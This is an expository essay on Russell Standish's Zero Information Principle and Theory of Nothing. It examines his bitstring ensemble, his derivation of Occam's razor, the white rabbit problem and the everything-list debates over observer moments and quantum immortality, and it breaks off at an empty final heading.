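# Russell Standish's Zero Information Principle and Theory of Nothing

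## What does it mean to say that everything contains no information?

The Zero Information Principle is the claim that the collection of all possible descriptions of worlds contains no information. The Australian mathematician Russell Standish uses it as the starting point of a theory about why the world looks as it does, which he presents in *Why Occam's Razor* (2000, published in 2004) and at greater length in the book *Theory of Nothing* (2006). He also assumes that whatever we observe must be compatible with our own existence, and from the two he tries to derive a preference for simple worlds and the mathematical form of quantum mechanics. Many of the ideas came out of the everything-list, an email forum about the idea that all possible universes exist, which the computer engineer Wei Dai opened with the message *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (1998). The book's title refers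 to the observation that the more a theory includes, the less it predicts without extra assumptions, so a theory that includes everything is by itself a theory of nothing.

### From the Library of Babel to bitstrings

Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" describes a library that holds every possible book of a fixed size: 410 pages, 40 lines to the page and 80 characters to the line, written with 25 symbols. *The Artifice of Babel*, which draws on William Goldbloom Bloch's study of the story, gives the number of books as 25 to the power 1,312,000. The library includes a true account of next year, along with an enormous number of false ones. To specify one particular book, a reader must choose a symbol for each of 1,312,000 places, which takes about 6.1 million yes-or-no answers, but specifying the whole library requires none of these choices. Standish's principle applies this observation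 to worlds instead of books.

Instead of books, Standish uses strings of bits, each bit a 0 or 1. In the mature form of the theory, a description is an infinite string of bits, which he takes as a complete record of a possible world. He calls the set of all such strings the ensemble of all descriptions, the Everything or the Plenitude. Because the ensemble is infinite, he can't compare its parts by counting their members. He needs a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of descriptions a size and works as a probability when the total is 1. He chooses the uniform measure, under which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as if set by a fair coin flip. Fixing the first bit then leaves half of the ensemble, and fixing n bits leaves a fraction 2^-n.

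The remaining ingredient is a reader. Standish treats an observer as something that turns descriptions into meanings after processing only finitely many of their bits. He mentions the need to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock quickly: the classifier uses a few features and ignores the rest, which he calls "don't care" bits. The function from descriptions to meanings is the observer map, written O. Two descriptions to which O gives the same meaning are equivalent for that observer, and the complexity of a meaning depends on how large a share of all descriptions carry it. For strings cut off at L bits, the book's formula is

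C = L − log₂(w) = −log₂(w / 2^L)

where w is the number of L-bit descriptions that share the meaning. With L = 10 there are 1,024 strings in all, and the formula gives:

| Meaning | w | C in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One exact string | 1 | 10 |
| The first three bits are 101 | 128 | 3 |
| The number of 1s is even | 512 | 1 |
| Anything except ten 0s | 1,023 | about 0.0014 |
| Any string at all | 1,024 | 0 |

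Complexity in this sense measures, in bits, how much a meaning restricts the choice of string. The definition extends to infinite strings because, although w and 2^L both grow without limit, their ratio settles. A meaning that fixes three bits has one eighth of the strings at length 10, at length 1,000 and at every length beyond, so its complexity stays at 3. A single infinite string has a share that shrinks to zero, so its complexity is infinite. The whole ensemble has a share of 1 at every length, so its complexity is zero. The whole is therefore simpler than any one of its members, as is also true of Borges's library.

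### Everything and Nothing

Standish also identifies the ensemble with Nothing. A constraint is any condition that a description has to meet, such as having 1 as its first bit. Each set of constraints corresponds to the set of descriptions that meet it. Adding a constraint either removes descriptions or leaves the set unchanged, so the empty set of constraints corresponds to the largest possible set of descriptions. Standish calls this empty set Nothing, and in his view the Everything and the Nothing are the same object presented in two ways.

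Standish credits a related idea to Hal Ruhl, a contributor to the everything-list who spent several years on what he called an All/Nothing model. In *My model presented more traditionally* (2002), Ruhl already held that "nothing" and "everything" work together as concepts. *Re: An All/Nothing multiverse model* (2004) gives his reason more clearly. Ruhl wanted a theory with no information in it, and he thought postulating an Everything alone was not enough, because defining a thing means distinguishing it from what it is not. An Everything without a Nothing would leave that distinction in place, so the theory would still contain some information. By the time of *My All:Nothing model* (2005), which compares his model with Standish's book, Ruhl had concluded that both must exist, since preferring one to the other would add net information.

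Ruhl's model also has a dynamic that Standish's duality lacks. The Nothing cannot determine whether it will persist, so it repeatedly breaks into the All to resolve the question, and this produces universes. Ruhl likened the argument to Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. In comments that Ruhl passed on to the list in November 2004, Eric Cavalcanti objected that Gödel's theorem has a precise meaning given certain axioms and no meaning outside them. This is a good objection, but it applies only to the dynamic. It does not resolve the worry about definition, which also applies to Standish.

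### Three ensembles

Standish's proposal builds on two earlier ones. The physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every self-consistent mathematical structure exists physically, in whatever way mathematics exists, without anyone producing it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) started from computation instead. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, he pointed out that computing all computable universes may take much less information than computing only ours. His ensemble consists of the programs of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and he imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs them all.

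Positing a programmer with a machine raises the question of where they came from. In the version of the paper prepared for the *Journal of Physics A*, Standish answered that the machine need not exist and that it does not matter which machine is meant, because a program for one will run on another if a translating program is added at the start. Christopher Maloney (1999), in *Re: White Rabbits and QM*, had already objected that Standish gave no justification for the first claim in an earlier draft. The objection was fair, because the ability of machines to imitate one another shows that the choice among them is flexible but leaves open whether programs can run with no machine at all. The ensemble of all descriptions avoids the difficulty because its strings do not run. They need no programmer, and observers interpret them.

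Standish also argued that Tegmark's ensemble must lie inside Schmidhuber's. A mathematical structure has a finite set of symbols, some axioms and some rules of inference, so one can encode the axioms in a bitstring and the rules in a program that lists the theorems. Maloney called this a persistent error, writing that being able to match each apple with an orange does not put the apples among the oranges. Standish has shown that a program can represent each such structure, but containment also requires the premise that a structure is nothing more than its description. Standish conceded in a footnote that his encoding covers only the mathematical systems whose theorems a program can list.

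Another footnote deals with uncomputable numbers, whose digits no program can produce. The ensemble of programs excludes them, and Standish asked in reply whether such "peculiar mathematical beasts" deserved physical existence. This is more a statement of taste than an argument, and it fits poorly with the principle, since excluding a class of objects is a constraint. The ensemble of all descriptions largely avoids this problem because it contains every infinite string, including the uncomputable ones. Nearly all infinite strings are uncomputable, because programs can be numbered one by one and infinite strings cannot. But the ensemble still doesn't include all of mathematics. For example, there are more sets of infinite strings than infinite strings, so most of those sets have no description of their own.

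### The 1999 message and the versions of the paper

The idea appears almost complete in an email to the list on 13 July 1999 (the 14th in Sydney, where Standish worked). In *White Rabbits, Measure and Max* (1999), Standish took up Dai's question of what measure to apply to different universes, and proposed that there are no finite strings. The first n bits of a string hold information, the others are "don't care" values, and under the uniform measure a world that needs n bits gets a weight of 2^-n. The set in which no bit matters has "zero information, and measure = 1". He doubted that one should restrict the ensemble to computer programs, because he thought there could be information without computation. George Levy replied the same day with a list of facts that he thought the discussion had established, the first of which was that the whole has zero information.

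By November 1999 Standish was circulating a draft of the paper built on Schmidhuber's programs. It described them as infinite bitstrings and matched them one to one with the whole numbers. Maloney was right to respond "Huh?", because no such matching exists. Given any numbered list of infinite strings, one can construct a string that differs from the first in its first bit, from the second in its second bit and so on, so it is nowhere on the list. The *Journal of Physics A* version has programs that halt, and finite strings, which can be numbered. But no probability measure can give all finite strings equal weight, since infinitely many equal shares add up either to zero or to infinity. The claim that the set had zero information therefore rested only on the remark that "no bits are specified". Standish still kept the core of his email in that version. He started from the uniform measure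 and grouped together all strings that share their first n bits, treating the later ones as "don't care" bits, so the size of a group falls exponentially with the information it encodes. The grouping makes most sense if every string is infinite, as descriptions are in the mature form of the theory.

It is unknown who named the principle. The November 1999 draft already contains the statement that it "has been called" the zero information principle, without naming anyone, and the phrase also appears in the later version. The July 1999 email uses the term "minimum information principle" for the separate claim that we should expect to find ourselves in a simple world.

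### What the zero amounts to

On Standish's formula, saying that the ensemble has zero information means that it has probability 1, since −log₂(1) = 0. The whole of any probability space has probability 1, so Standish can fairly say that his choice of alphabet and measure does not affect the result. It would hold with 25 symbols instead of two, or with a biased coin instead of a fair one. But this also makes the result easy to obtain. If one decides that only strings beginning with 101 are possible, and rescales the measure so that their total probability is 1, the set of those strings has zero information as well. The formula compares parts with a whole that someone has already chosen, so it cannot determine which whole to choose.

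Infinite strings raise a sharper difficulty. If we remove from the ensemble every string that a program can generate, including all strings that repeat a pattern forever, what is left still has probability 1 and complexity zero. This is because the removed strings are infinitely many but countable, and any countable set has size zero on the uniform measure. An ensemble without a single computable world therefore has the same complexity as the Everything, so zero information in this sense cannot single out the Everything. The empty set of constraints does single it out, so the principle depends more on the duality than on the formula that gives it its name.

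Kolmogorov complexity, the more usual measure, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a chosen universal computer. By this measure, a typical string of a million bits needs a program of about a million bits, while a program that counts through all finite strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) takes only a line or two, which is still more than zero. Schmidhuber claimed only that generating all universes may take a shorter program than generating one. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, likewise put the algorithmic information of the universe "close to zero", arguing from physics that if quantum mechanics holds universally, most of the apparent information belongs to the viewpoint of observers inside. Milan Ćirković (2001), in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, used physics to challenge such a claim, citing among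 other things the evaporation of black holes. The zero in Standish's formula follows from the definition, so no observation of a black hole could count against it.

The definition requires an alphabet, the notion of an infinite sequence, set theory to collect the sequences, and a measure. Standish says openly, before he turns to quantum mechanics, that he assumes the accepted axioms of set theory and probability. A defender can answer that these belong to our way of talking about the ensemble and not to the ensemble itself. That may be right, but then the ensemble has to exist independently of the mathematics that defines it, which is a substantial philosophical position that the formula does not support.

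### Does it explain why anything exists?

The main difficulty with calling the Everything a Nothing is that an absence of constraints is compatible with either everything or nothing existing. A catalogue search with no filters returns every book in the library, but if the library is empty, it returns none. When people ask why there is something rather than nothing, they mean by "nothing" an absence of things. In Standish's scheme, that would be the empty set of descriptions, which corresponds to constraints so strict that no string can meet them all. Its share of the ensemble is zero, so its complexity on his formula is infinite, whereas the complexity of the Everything is zero.

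That last result does not establish the full ensemble, which contains no information, as the natural default, because an empty world comes out infinitely complex only when the calculation begins with all the strings in place. Without that starting point, simplicity does not obviously favour either the empty world or the full ensemble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, for a test made up of questions of the form "Does x exist?", no rule is shorter than "Always answer no!" The rule of always answering yes is just as short. Ruhl's worry therefore returns, because choosing between the two rules takes one bit.

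In the 2007 list thread *Justifying the Theory of Everything*, a contributor named Jason asked why one should believe in the ensemble at all. Levy answered that zero information needs the least explanation, since any other amount would need a reason, and that reason would need another. Dai found the appeal to zero information about as attractive as the view that mathematical truth exists independently, and added that leaving anything out would be arbitrary, "given that anything exists at all". With that proviso, the argument is a respectable one for preferring everything to some selection of things, but it does not explain why there is anything to select from.

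Standish claimed more in the same thread, where he said the theory dissolves four problems: "Why anything bothers to exist", Occam's razor, induction and the structure of quantum mechanics. He admitted that it creates a new mystery about why observers' surroundings must be compatible with their existence, but thought trading four mysteries for one was "not a bad deal". This indirect defence makes belief in the ensemble depend on whether the other derivations succeed.

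Stephen Hawking's version of the question of existence suits Standish's theory better. In *A Brief History of Time*, he asked what "breathes fire into the equations" and makes a universe for them to describe. In Schmidhuber's picture, the Great Programmer could do this by running the programs. Standish replaces the programmer with the observer, who reads a description and finds a world in it. If being a world just means being a world for someone, nothing more is needed. But the observer is also part of the ensemble. Observers can turn descriptions into worlds only if descriptions containing observers already exist, and Hawking's question was about whether the strings exist in the first place.

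## Does the principle explain why simple theories succeed?

Standish opens *Why Occam's Razor* with the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark on "the unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics". Scientists choose between theories partly by their simplicity, as Occam's razor recommends, and the simple ones predict experiments surprisingly well. Standish wants to derive this success from the ensemble of all descriptions, and his indirect defence of the ensemble depends on whether he can.

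### From random bits to simple worlds

The derivation starts with the infinite strings, the uniform measure and the observer map O. If O stops after reading a prefix p of |p| bits, all the strings that begin with p get the same meaning, and together they make up a fraction 2^-|p| of the ensemble. Several prefixes may lead to the same meaning s, so Standish adds up their shares:

P_O(s) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all prefixes p that O reads as s

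If O reads both 101 and 0110 as "lion", for example, that meaning has a share of 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16. A meaning that depends on a single 3-bit prefix has a share of 1/8, and one that depends on a single 10-bit prefix has a share of 1/1,024. The first share is 128 times as large because the shorter prefix leaves seven more bits free, and 2^7 is 128.

The last step is the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were randomly drawn from all observers in some class. Standish takes it to mean that we should expect to live in one of the universes with the greatest measure among those that can contain observers. Since measure falls as complexity rises, this will be one of the simplest such universes. Requiring observers rules out worlds too simple to contain them. In a July 1999 email, Standish expected a world with a short description but great "logical depth", meaning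 that the description takes a long time to unfold. We should therefore find simple laws and a long evolution.

This last step is weak because a world can be more probable than any one of its rivals but less probable than all of them together. Suppose O identifies a simple world from the three bits 101 and needs ten bits to identify any other. There are then 896 other worlds with a combined share of 7/8, and if all the worlds contain equally many observers, a randomly chosen observer will probably be in one of those 896. Alastair Malcolm, another member of the everything-list, stated the general condition in *Re: White Rabbits, Measure and Max* (1999). A world that needs n bits outweighs its rivals of about m bits only if there are fewer than 2^(m−n) of them, which is 128 in this example. Malcolm worried that worlds with irregularities nobody sees, such as rabbits under the floorboards or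 in the Andromeda galaxy, might be numerous enough to dominate. In his paper, Standish compares worlds one at a time and does not count them.

### Where the zero comes in

None of these steps uses the claim that the ensemble contains no information. The preference for worlds that need few bits comes from the uniform measure and from the observer's habit of stopping early. With a biased coin, the ensemble would still contain no information, but the preference could reverse. If each bit were 1 with probability 0.9, a prefix of ten 1s would have a share of about 0.35 and the prefix 000 would have 0.001, so a world that needs ten bits could outweigh one that needs three by about 350 to 1.

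The principle may still give a reason to choose the uniform measure. In *Re: Predictions & duplications* (2001), Standish called it the simplest option because it involves no bias in the selection, and a biased coin would seem to be an extra fact about the ensemble. However, whether a measure is unbiased depends on how one labels the possibilities. In the list thread *Re: White Rabbit vs. Tegmark* (2005), Paddy Leahy gave the standard example that if a number is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its square is not. The square falls below 0.5 about 71% of the time. Bitstrings can be read as binary fractions, so a uniform measure on them is also uniform relative to a particular way of writing worlds down.

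Standish's explanation of the success of science also has a problem, because it needs two senses of "simple" to match. On his formula for complexity, simple worlds have large shares by definition, whereas physicists call a theory simple if a few equations generate many observations. He connects the two senses through Kolmogorov complexity, the measure based on shortest programs.

### Programs instead of strings

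Ray Solomonoff had already connected probability with short programs in 1964. His universal distribution also starts with random bits, but a universal computer runs them as a program, and the output is the data. A 100-bit program can print a billion orderly bits, so orderly outputs get far more weight than they would if the random bits were themselves the data. Schmidhuber's Great Programmer uses such a computer to generate universes. For Standish, the crucial difference is that Schmidhuber derives Occam's razor from the limits of the machine that generates the universe, while Standish himself derives it from the limits of the observer.

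Schmidhuber's version does yield predictions. In *Re: Turing vs math* (1999), he noted that the probability of a future, given our past, is proportional to the prior probability of the past and future together. If a short program can generate our past, the most likely futures are those that keep the program for the whole history short. Many complex universes begin like ours and then become irregular, but their probability is low.

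A short program can take a very long time to run, so in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior", which also favours universes that are quick to compute. He considered the fastest way of computing all universes and gave everything still uncomputed at time t a combined probability of 1/t. The chance of our universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is therefore at most 2^-n. He also predicted that apparently random events, such as the beta decay of an atomic nucleus, follow hidden patterns produced by a short and fast pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks random.

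One list member objected that the speed prior gives a random string of n bits a probability of about 2^-2n, while other priors give it about 2^-n, and suspected that this excessive penalty produced the prediction. Schmidhuber answered that the other priors in his paper also give vanishing probability to truly random universes, and that the speed prior adds only that the generator must be fast. Standish's ensemble suggests the opposite, because nearly all its strings are uncomputable and any bits that a law does not determine should be truly random. The two theories therefore disagree about whether beta decay is truly random. Finding the generator would be strong evidence for Schmidhuber, but failing to find it would be only weak evidence against him, since the output of a good generator is hard to tell from noise.

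### The white rabbit problem

If every possible world exists, some worlds match ours up to this moment and then fall into disorder. The philosopher John Leslie argued that this undermines induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Members of the everything-list called this threat to induction the white rabbit problem, after the rabbit in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

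The problem is severe under the uniform measure because each new bit is independent of all the earlier ones. If a string has alternated between 0 and 1 for a million bits, the next ten continue the pattern with probability 1/1,024, the same as after the first twenty. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2010) points out in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that all methods of prediction do equally badly on average against uniform noise. Under the universal distribution, the pattern is much more likely to continue than to break, because a program that alternates forever is very short, while one that alternates for a million bits and then stops must also encode when to stop and what to do next. If that takes 25 more bits, the break is about 33 million times less likely than the continuation.

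Standish worked out his reply with Malcolm in July 1999. In his message of 15 July, he imagined our universe as a program with a bug that makes it read on into the "don't care" bits. Most of the time the result would be noise that nobody recognised as a fault. A flying rabbit would require a specific pattern of roughly 10^23 bits, so its probability would be 2 to the power −10^23. The published paper gives the example of air molecules forming a fire-breathing dragon, and estimates that the description would have to specify the states of some 10^30 molecules. The paper adds that evolution has made us robust classifiers. Changing one bit of a computer program often changes its output completely, but a brain, like an artificial neural network, can recognise a lion from noisy data.

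Malcolm wrote on 17 July that Standish "may just have come up with the solution". He had previously thought that rabbits must predominate in the end, because an infinite string has room for infinitely many of them. He now reasoned that if only finitely many kinds of rabbit are visible, they are spread so thinly along the string that their infinite number does not matter. That seems right, since an observer who reads a finite stretch will almost certainly never reach one. In *WR/Induction failure problem*, Malcolm (2000) later put the case to Leslie in terms of axioms. If our universe needs m axioms and a universe where the laws suddenly change needs m + p, then many more of the longer lists of axioms contain ours than contain the other universe's, because the extra p places can hold anything.

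### Continuing order or unnoticed disorder?

The reply shows that any particular miracle is improbable, but under the uniform measure so is any particular continuation of normal life. Among the 1,024 equally likely sequences for the next ten bits, one continues the pattern and one spells out a rabbit. The other 1,022 do neither, so an observer who reads the bits directly should expect random noise.

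Standish can answer that O treats the static as no change. An observer whose map returns "all is well" for 1,023 of the 1,024 sequences would rarely notice anything wrong. But this explains why observers overlook disorder, not why scientists find order when they look closely. If astronomers predict the time of an eclipse to thirty binary digits, the probability under the uniform measure that all thirty prove correct is about one in a billion. Astronomers find order in these digits without discarding any as noise.

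The 1999 message offers a better explanation, because it assumes a universal machine "by way of concreteness". The regularity then continues because a short program keeps running. The paper makes a similar assumption when it contrasts the dragon with "the simple specification of the big bang and the laws of physics". That specification is simple only if something generates billions of years of history from it. If O can do this, Standish's probabilities resemble Solomonoff's, and order continues for Solomonoff's reason. If O only classifies the bits it reads, the reply does not explain why order continues.

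The paper's formal version of robustness does not determine which kind of map O is. It requires that, within the set of descriptions sharing a given meaning, each connected piece have a nonzero share. But under the usual definition of closeness between infinite bitstrings, each connected piece is a single string with zero share, so no map could satisfy this condition. If only each meaning as a whole must have a nonzero share, every map that stops after finitely many bits satisfies the condition. Tolerance of errors in the bits O reads is a separate assumption.

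A list member who signed as James gave a different answer in *RE: Turing vs math* (1999). He held that our universe does become irregular in most of its branches, but that we never experience this because we die in them. This may explain why we never see disorder that destroys brains, but it does not explain the absence of harmless miracles, such as a rabbit with a pocket watch, because observers would survive to see them.

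### Whose simplicity?

The observer map O determines how many bits each meaning requires, so it also determines which worlds count as simple. One map might assign the three-bit string 101 to an orderly world and require ten bits to identify a world full of flying rabbits. Another might swap these lengths, making the rabbit world 128 times more probable than the orderly one for that observer.

Wei Dai raised a related objection in 2001, which Standish quotes in *Re: to Russell Standish* (2001). If simplicity is relative to how we process information, the theory cannot explain why we process it that way. Assigning probabilities to the possible ways of processing would bring back an absolute measure over strings, which Standish wanted to avoid. Standish replied that any observer who sorts all inputs into categories is enough to resolve the white rabbit problem. He admitted that he did not know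 why we have human intelligence rather than an ant's. His reply does not answer Dai, since both of the maps above sort every input.

This difficulty also arises, in a milder form, for universal computers. A list member pointed out to Schmidhuber in 1999 that one can build a machine on which a flying-rabbit universe has a very short program. Schmidhuber answered with the invariance theorem. The program that translates between two universal machines has a fixed length, so their measures of complexity differ by at most a constant, however long the string. A specially built machine can therefore favour a few rabbit universes, but it can't reorder the ensemble as a whole. In *Re: Flying rabbits and dragons* (1999), Jacques Mallah still thought that one needed a natural measure over the machines themselves. The difficulty is more serious for Standish, because the theorem applies only to universal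 machines and he allows much less capable observers.

Leahy suspected that the approach was circular. People in an obviously complex universe, he argued, would write papers calling measures that favor complexity "natural". Hal Finney replied that mathematicians had developed the universal distribution and the theory of program length without trying to explain our universe. He also proposed a test. Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a rule of a few lines, can carry out any computation and might even support the evolution of intelligence, yet our physics looks far more complicated. If we should expect the simplest world that can contain observers, then either our universe is much simpler than it seems or worlds like Life cannot sustain living beings. This test poses a real risk to the theory, although nobody yet knows how to check whether worlds like Life can sustain living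 beings.

### A map that always halts

Standish's link to Kolmogorov complexity has a more technical fault, because it relies on two conditions for O that no machine can satisfy together. His paper says that O is equivalent to a Turing machine "for which every input halts", because an observer who never finished interpreting would cease to be. It then says that a description's complexity is approximately its Kolmogorov complexity if O is a universal prefix machine, a type of universal computer on which no complete program is the beginning of another.

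The proof uses König's lemma, the result that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point must contain an infinite path. The prefixes after which O reads another bit form a tree, with at most two branches at each point because the next bit is either 0 or 1. If the tree were infinite, it would contain an infinite path, which would be a string that O never stopped reading. But O halts on every string, so the tree is finite. O therefore never reads more than some fixed number N of bits, so it can return at most 2^N different meanings.

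If N is 10, for example, O has at most 1,024 meanings, and none has a complexity above 10 bits. Kolmogorov complexity has no upper limit, so the two measures cannot agree in general. A universal machine can print infinitely many different strings, and by the same lemma it must run forever on some inputs. In the October 2001 message, Standish cited a figure that puts the chance of a random input making the machine run forever above 0.7. A few days later he described an observer's categories as countable and "possibly finite", but they must be finite if O always halts.

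Standish could accept the limit, which is plausible for creatures with finite brains. But he would then lose both the link to Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem, so nothing would guarantee that an observer's simple worlds are simple in the physicist's sense. Alternatively, he could let O be universal and consider only the strings on which it halts. This would restore the link, but he would be putting the universal computer he removed from outside the world back inside the observer. The paper also describes O as a machine that assigns a new meaning after every bit it reads. Such an observer can go through infinitely many meanings in an endless life, but only finitely many are possible after any given number of bits, so the limit still applies at each stage.

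### Locating the observer

Hutter avoids some of these problems by treating the observer as part of the theory. He considers a string made by writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another. A tiny program generates it, and it contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But we can't predict anything from the string until we know where in it to look, and specifying that place takes as many bits as the record itself. Hutter calls this model a theory of nothing, a phrase Standish used as a title four years earlier.

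Hutter therefore scores a theory by the length of the program q that generates the world plus the length of the program s that picks out the observer's experience. Ordinary large universes do well on this test. He estimates that it takes about 75 bits to single out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick the Earth among its planets and 33 to pick one person among seven billion. This adds only 111 bits to the score of a theory that predicts much more than one with the Earth at the centre.

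By this measure, the information missing from Standish's ensemble reappears in the bits needed to locate our world within it. Standish counts the bits that O reads but takes O itself as given, whereas Hutter also counts the bits in the observer's program. Building a flying rabbit into the observer map would therefore add the bits needed to specify the rabbit. Hutter's score still depends on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits the effect of that choice.

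Hutter also proves a version of Occam's razor. He assumes that the world is computable and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some length L, and then lets L grow. If the shortest program that reproduces our past has l bits, any unread bits can follow it, so about 2^(L−l) programs produce the same output. A future that raises the length of the shortest program to l′ then has a probability of about 2^-(l′−l). Past order makes future order likely here because Hutter applies Standish's argument about "don't care" bits to programs. The proof assumes that programs generate worlds, an assumption Standish had hoped to avoid.

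The physicist Markus Müller goes further and does not assume an external world. In a 2020 paper in the journal *Quantum*, he began with an observer's present state and used Solomonoff's algorithmic probability to assign probabilities to the next one. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), he presents the latest form of the view as the assumption that universal induction would in principle work in every situation. This assumption builds Occam's razor into the theory, so the theory cannot count as an independent derivation of the razor. But it lets Müller predict that observers will typically see what they would see if they lived in an external world with simple, probabilistic laws. In his theory, different observers need not always share one world, and objective reality is only an approximate description.

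Müller's approach also replaces self-sampling's method of counting observers. Some cosmological models imply that Boltzmann brains, which form from random fluctuations and have false memories, vastly outnumber brains that evolved on planets. Treating ourselves as a random draw from all these brains would suggest that we are probably Boltzmann brains and should expect our surroundings to dissolve into disorder. Müller holds that we should never bet on that happening, however many Boltzmann brains exist, because their number does not determine what an observer should expect to see next.

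## What does the theory say an observer should expect to experience?

Before Müller, Standish asked what an observer will see next within the ensemble of all descriptions. He divides experience into steps called observer moments, each of which is the set of descriptions compatible with what the observer knows at that step. An observer who has read the bits 101 could be in any description that begins with 101, so the moment has a measure of 1/8. The next bit narrows the set to descriptions that begin with 1010 or to those that begin with 1011, and each of these sets has a measure of 1/16. The probability of a next moment is its measure divided by the measure of the present moment, so each has a probability of 1/2 here.

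### Time and the Occam catastrophe

Moving from one moment to the next presupposes an order, which Standish makes explicit in his TIME postulate that observers must compare states in an ordered sequence. To notice that a light has come on, for example, an observer must compare the present light with the earlier darkness. The steps in the sequence need not be continuous. Comparison alone does not require an order in time, because a person can compare two colours in a single glance. The order comes from the further idea that observers take in a description a few bits at a time. In *The importance of the observer in science*, Standish distinguishes this psychological time, which has a past, present and future, from the coordinate that clocks measure, and argues that both are real.

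Simpler worlds have greater measure, so on simplicity alone, we should expect to observe almost nothing. For example, if a blank, lifeless world takes 5 bits to specify and a world that can support life takes 500, the blank one has 2^495 times the measure. Standish calls this problem the Occam catastrophe and avoids it with the anthropic principle, his assumption that what we observe must be compatible with our existence.

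The anthropic principle is close to a tautology for someone who believes in an external world, since a brain must be somewhere that brains can exist. But Standish gives priority to appearances, and nothing in his definition of the observer map puts the observer inside the description. He concedes in *Why Occam's Razor* that we might inhabit a virtual reality whose laws could not support us. Someone playing a video game can spend hours in a world of falling blocks because their brain is elsewhere. In the later paper, he calls the principle "somewhat of a mystery" on his view and asks why we don't spend our whole lives dreaming a reality that has nothing to do with us.

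Standish answers that "we can only suppose" that consciousness requires self-awareness. A self-aware observer has to find itself in what it observes, so the observed world must be complex enough to contain it. This conjecture is reasonable, but Standish has no independent evidence for it and adopts it because the theory would otherwise make a false prediction. It may also be too weak, because a mind in a blank world could be aware of its own thoughts without observing a body, let alone one that physics and evolution could have produced. To exclude the lifeless world, Standish needs self-awareness to require a physical self that the laws of the observed world can sustain.

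### Would an immortal expect to be old?

Standish's rule for the next moment is called the relative self-sampling assumption, or RSSA, because it makes each probability relative to the present moment. The absolute version, the ASSA, treats the present moment as a random draw from all observer moments, weighted by measure. Members of the everything-list argued about the two for years. In a July 2000 message, Standish quoted Jacques Mallah as calling the ASSA "correct" and the RSSA "idiotic".

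Much of the argument was about quantum immortality. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the world. A person in mortal danger therefore survives in some branches and dies in the others, where they experience nothing. Supporters conclude that everyone should expect to go on living from their own point of view.

Mallah objected that an immortal would almost always be extremely old. A random moment from a life of a million years has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in the first century, and for an endless life with every year weighted equally, the chance is zero. Under the ASSA, our ordinary ages are therefore strong evidence against this kind of immortality.

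Standish replied that only the moment of birth is a random draw. Each later moment is conditional on the one before, so an immortal also passes through age 40 and should not be surprised to be 40. In the 2000 message he argued that age is relevant to the question, so it is wrong to treat all the moments of a life as interchangeable. He thought the ASSA suited some other questions.

The reply is coherent, but it has an odd consequence for people who forget their age. Suppose a patient wakes with no memories and wonders whether human lives last 80 years or a million. Because the patient remembers nothing that would fix their age, Standish's method adds up the histories that could have led to the present moment. If lives last a million years and each year has equal weight, nearly all of those histories are very long. Learning that they are 40 therefore gives the patient strong evidence that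 lives last 80 years. A 40-year-old who never lost their memory gets no such evidence from the RSSA, even though both people now know the same relevant facts. Standish would have to explain why forgetting and relearning one's age should make this difference.

Mallah's objection has a gap too, because the years of an endless life need not have equal weight. Suppose a person's measure stays constant until age 100 and then halves every year, because they die in half of the remaining branches. The years after 100 together have the same weight as one earlier year (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on), so they make up only 1/101 of the total. The ASSA then gives a 99% chance of being under 100, even though the person lives forever in some branch.

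Mallah returned to the subject in a 2009 paper, "Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'". According to a critical comment on the LessWrong post *the map of quantum big world immortality*, the paper's main argument is about the fall in measure after a likely death. This is closer to the real disagreement. Ten years after the halving begins, the person has 1/1,024 of their former measure. Under the ASSA, most of their existence has gone, but under the RSSA, each year's survivors count as everything the person could experience next, so the loss never enters the calculation. Standish told the list in February 2009 that he found the paper disappointing, while a contributor to a 2019 list discussion maintained that nobody had satisfactorily rebutted Mallah.

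Standish's side also argued that we should all be children if the ASSA were true. They reasoned that an observer moment containing more history is more complex and has a smaller measure, so a random draw should favour early moments. This repeats the mistake of comparing worlds one at a time. A particular moment with ten more bits of history has 1/1,024 of the measure, but there are 1,024 such moments, and their total measure equals that of the moment they came from. Deaths reduce the total with age, but only gradually over most of a normal lifespan. In a life of 80 years with roughly constant measure, the chance of being over ten is 7/8, so being an adult is no evidence against the ASSA. Standish himself wrote in August 1999 that the measure in the RSSA was most likely that of many-worlds quantum mechanics, which branching does not reduce. The result could differ under Dai's combination of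 the ASSA with the universal distribution.

### What immortality requires

Bruno Marchal (2007) wrote in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* that the RSSA, unlike the ASSA, at least formally implies immortality. But the implication holds only if every observer moment has a successor. If a moment has none, there is no next moment to assign a probability to, and the experience ends. The argument for immortality therefore depends on the conjecture that no such dead ends exist.

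The ensemble of descriptions supports only part of this conjecture. Every finite string has continuations, so there are always more bits to read, but some continuations may contain no observer to read them. A successor moment must also be conscious and connected closely enough to the earlier one to belong to the same person. Someone slowly losing consciousness may reach a last moment even if the string goes on forever. The many-worlds interpretation does not settle the question either, because a branch in which the body survives may contain no experience.

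Alexey Turchin, in *Forever and Again*, lists a "copy-friendly" theory of personal identity among the main assumptions, meaning roughly that one can survive as a suitable copy. He answers the objection about falling measure by arguing that timelines can merge as minds become simpler, which could make up for the loss. However, a mind that merges with others because it has forgotten what made it different is a poor example of survival. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that rejecting immortality also has consequences that some physicalist defenders of many worlds would find unpalatable. One of its cases is a person who lives through a quantum suicide experiment and wonders whether their survival confirms the many-worlds interpretation.

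### Why not an ant?

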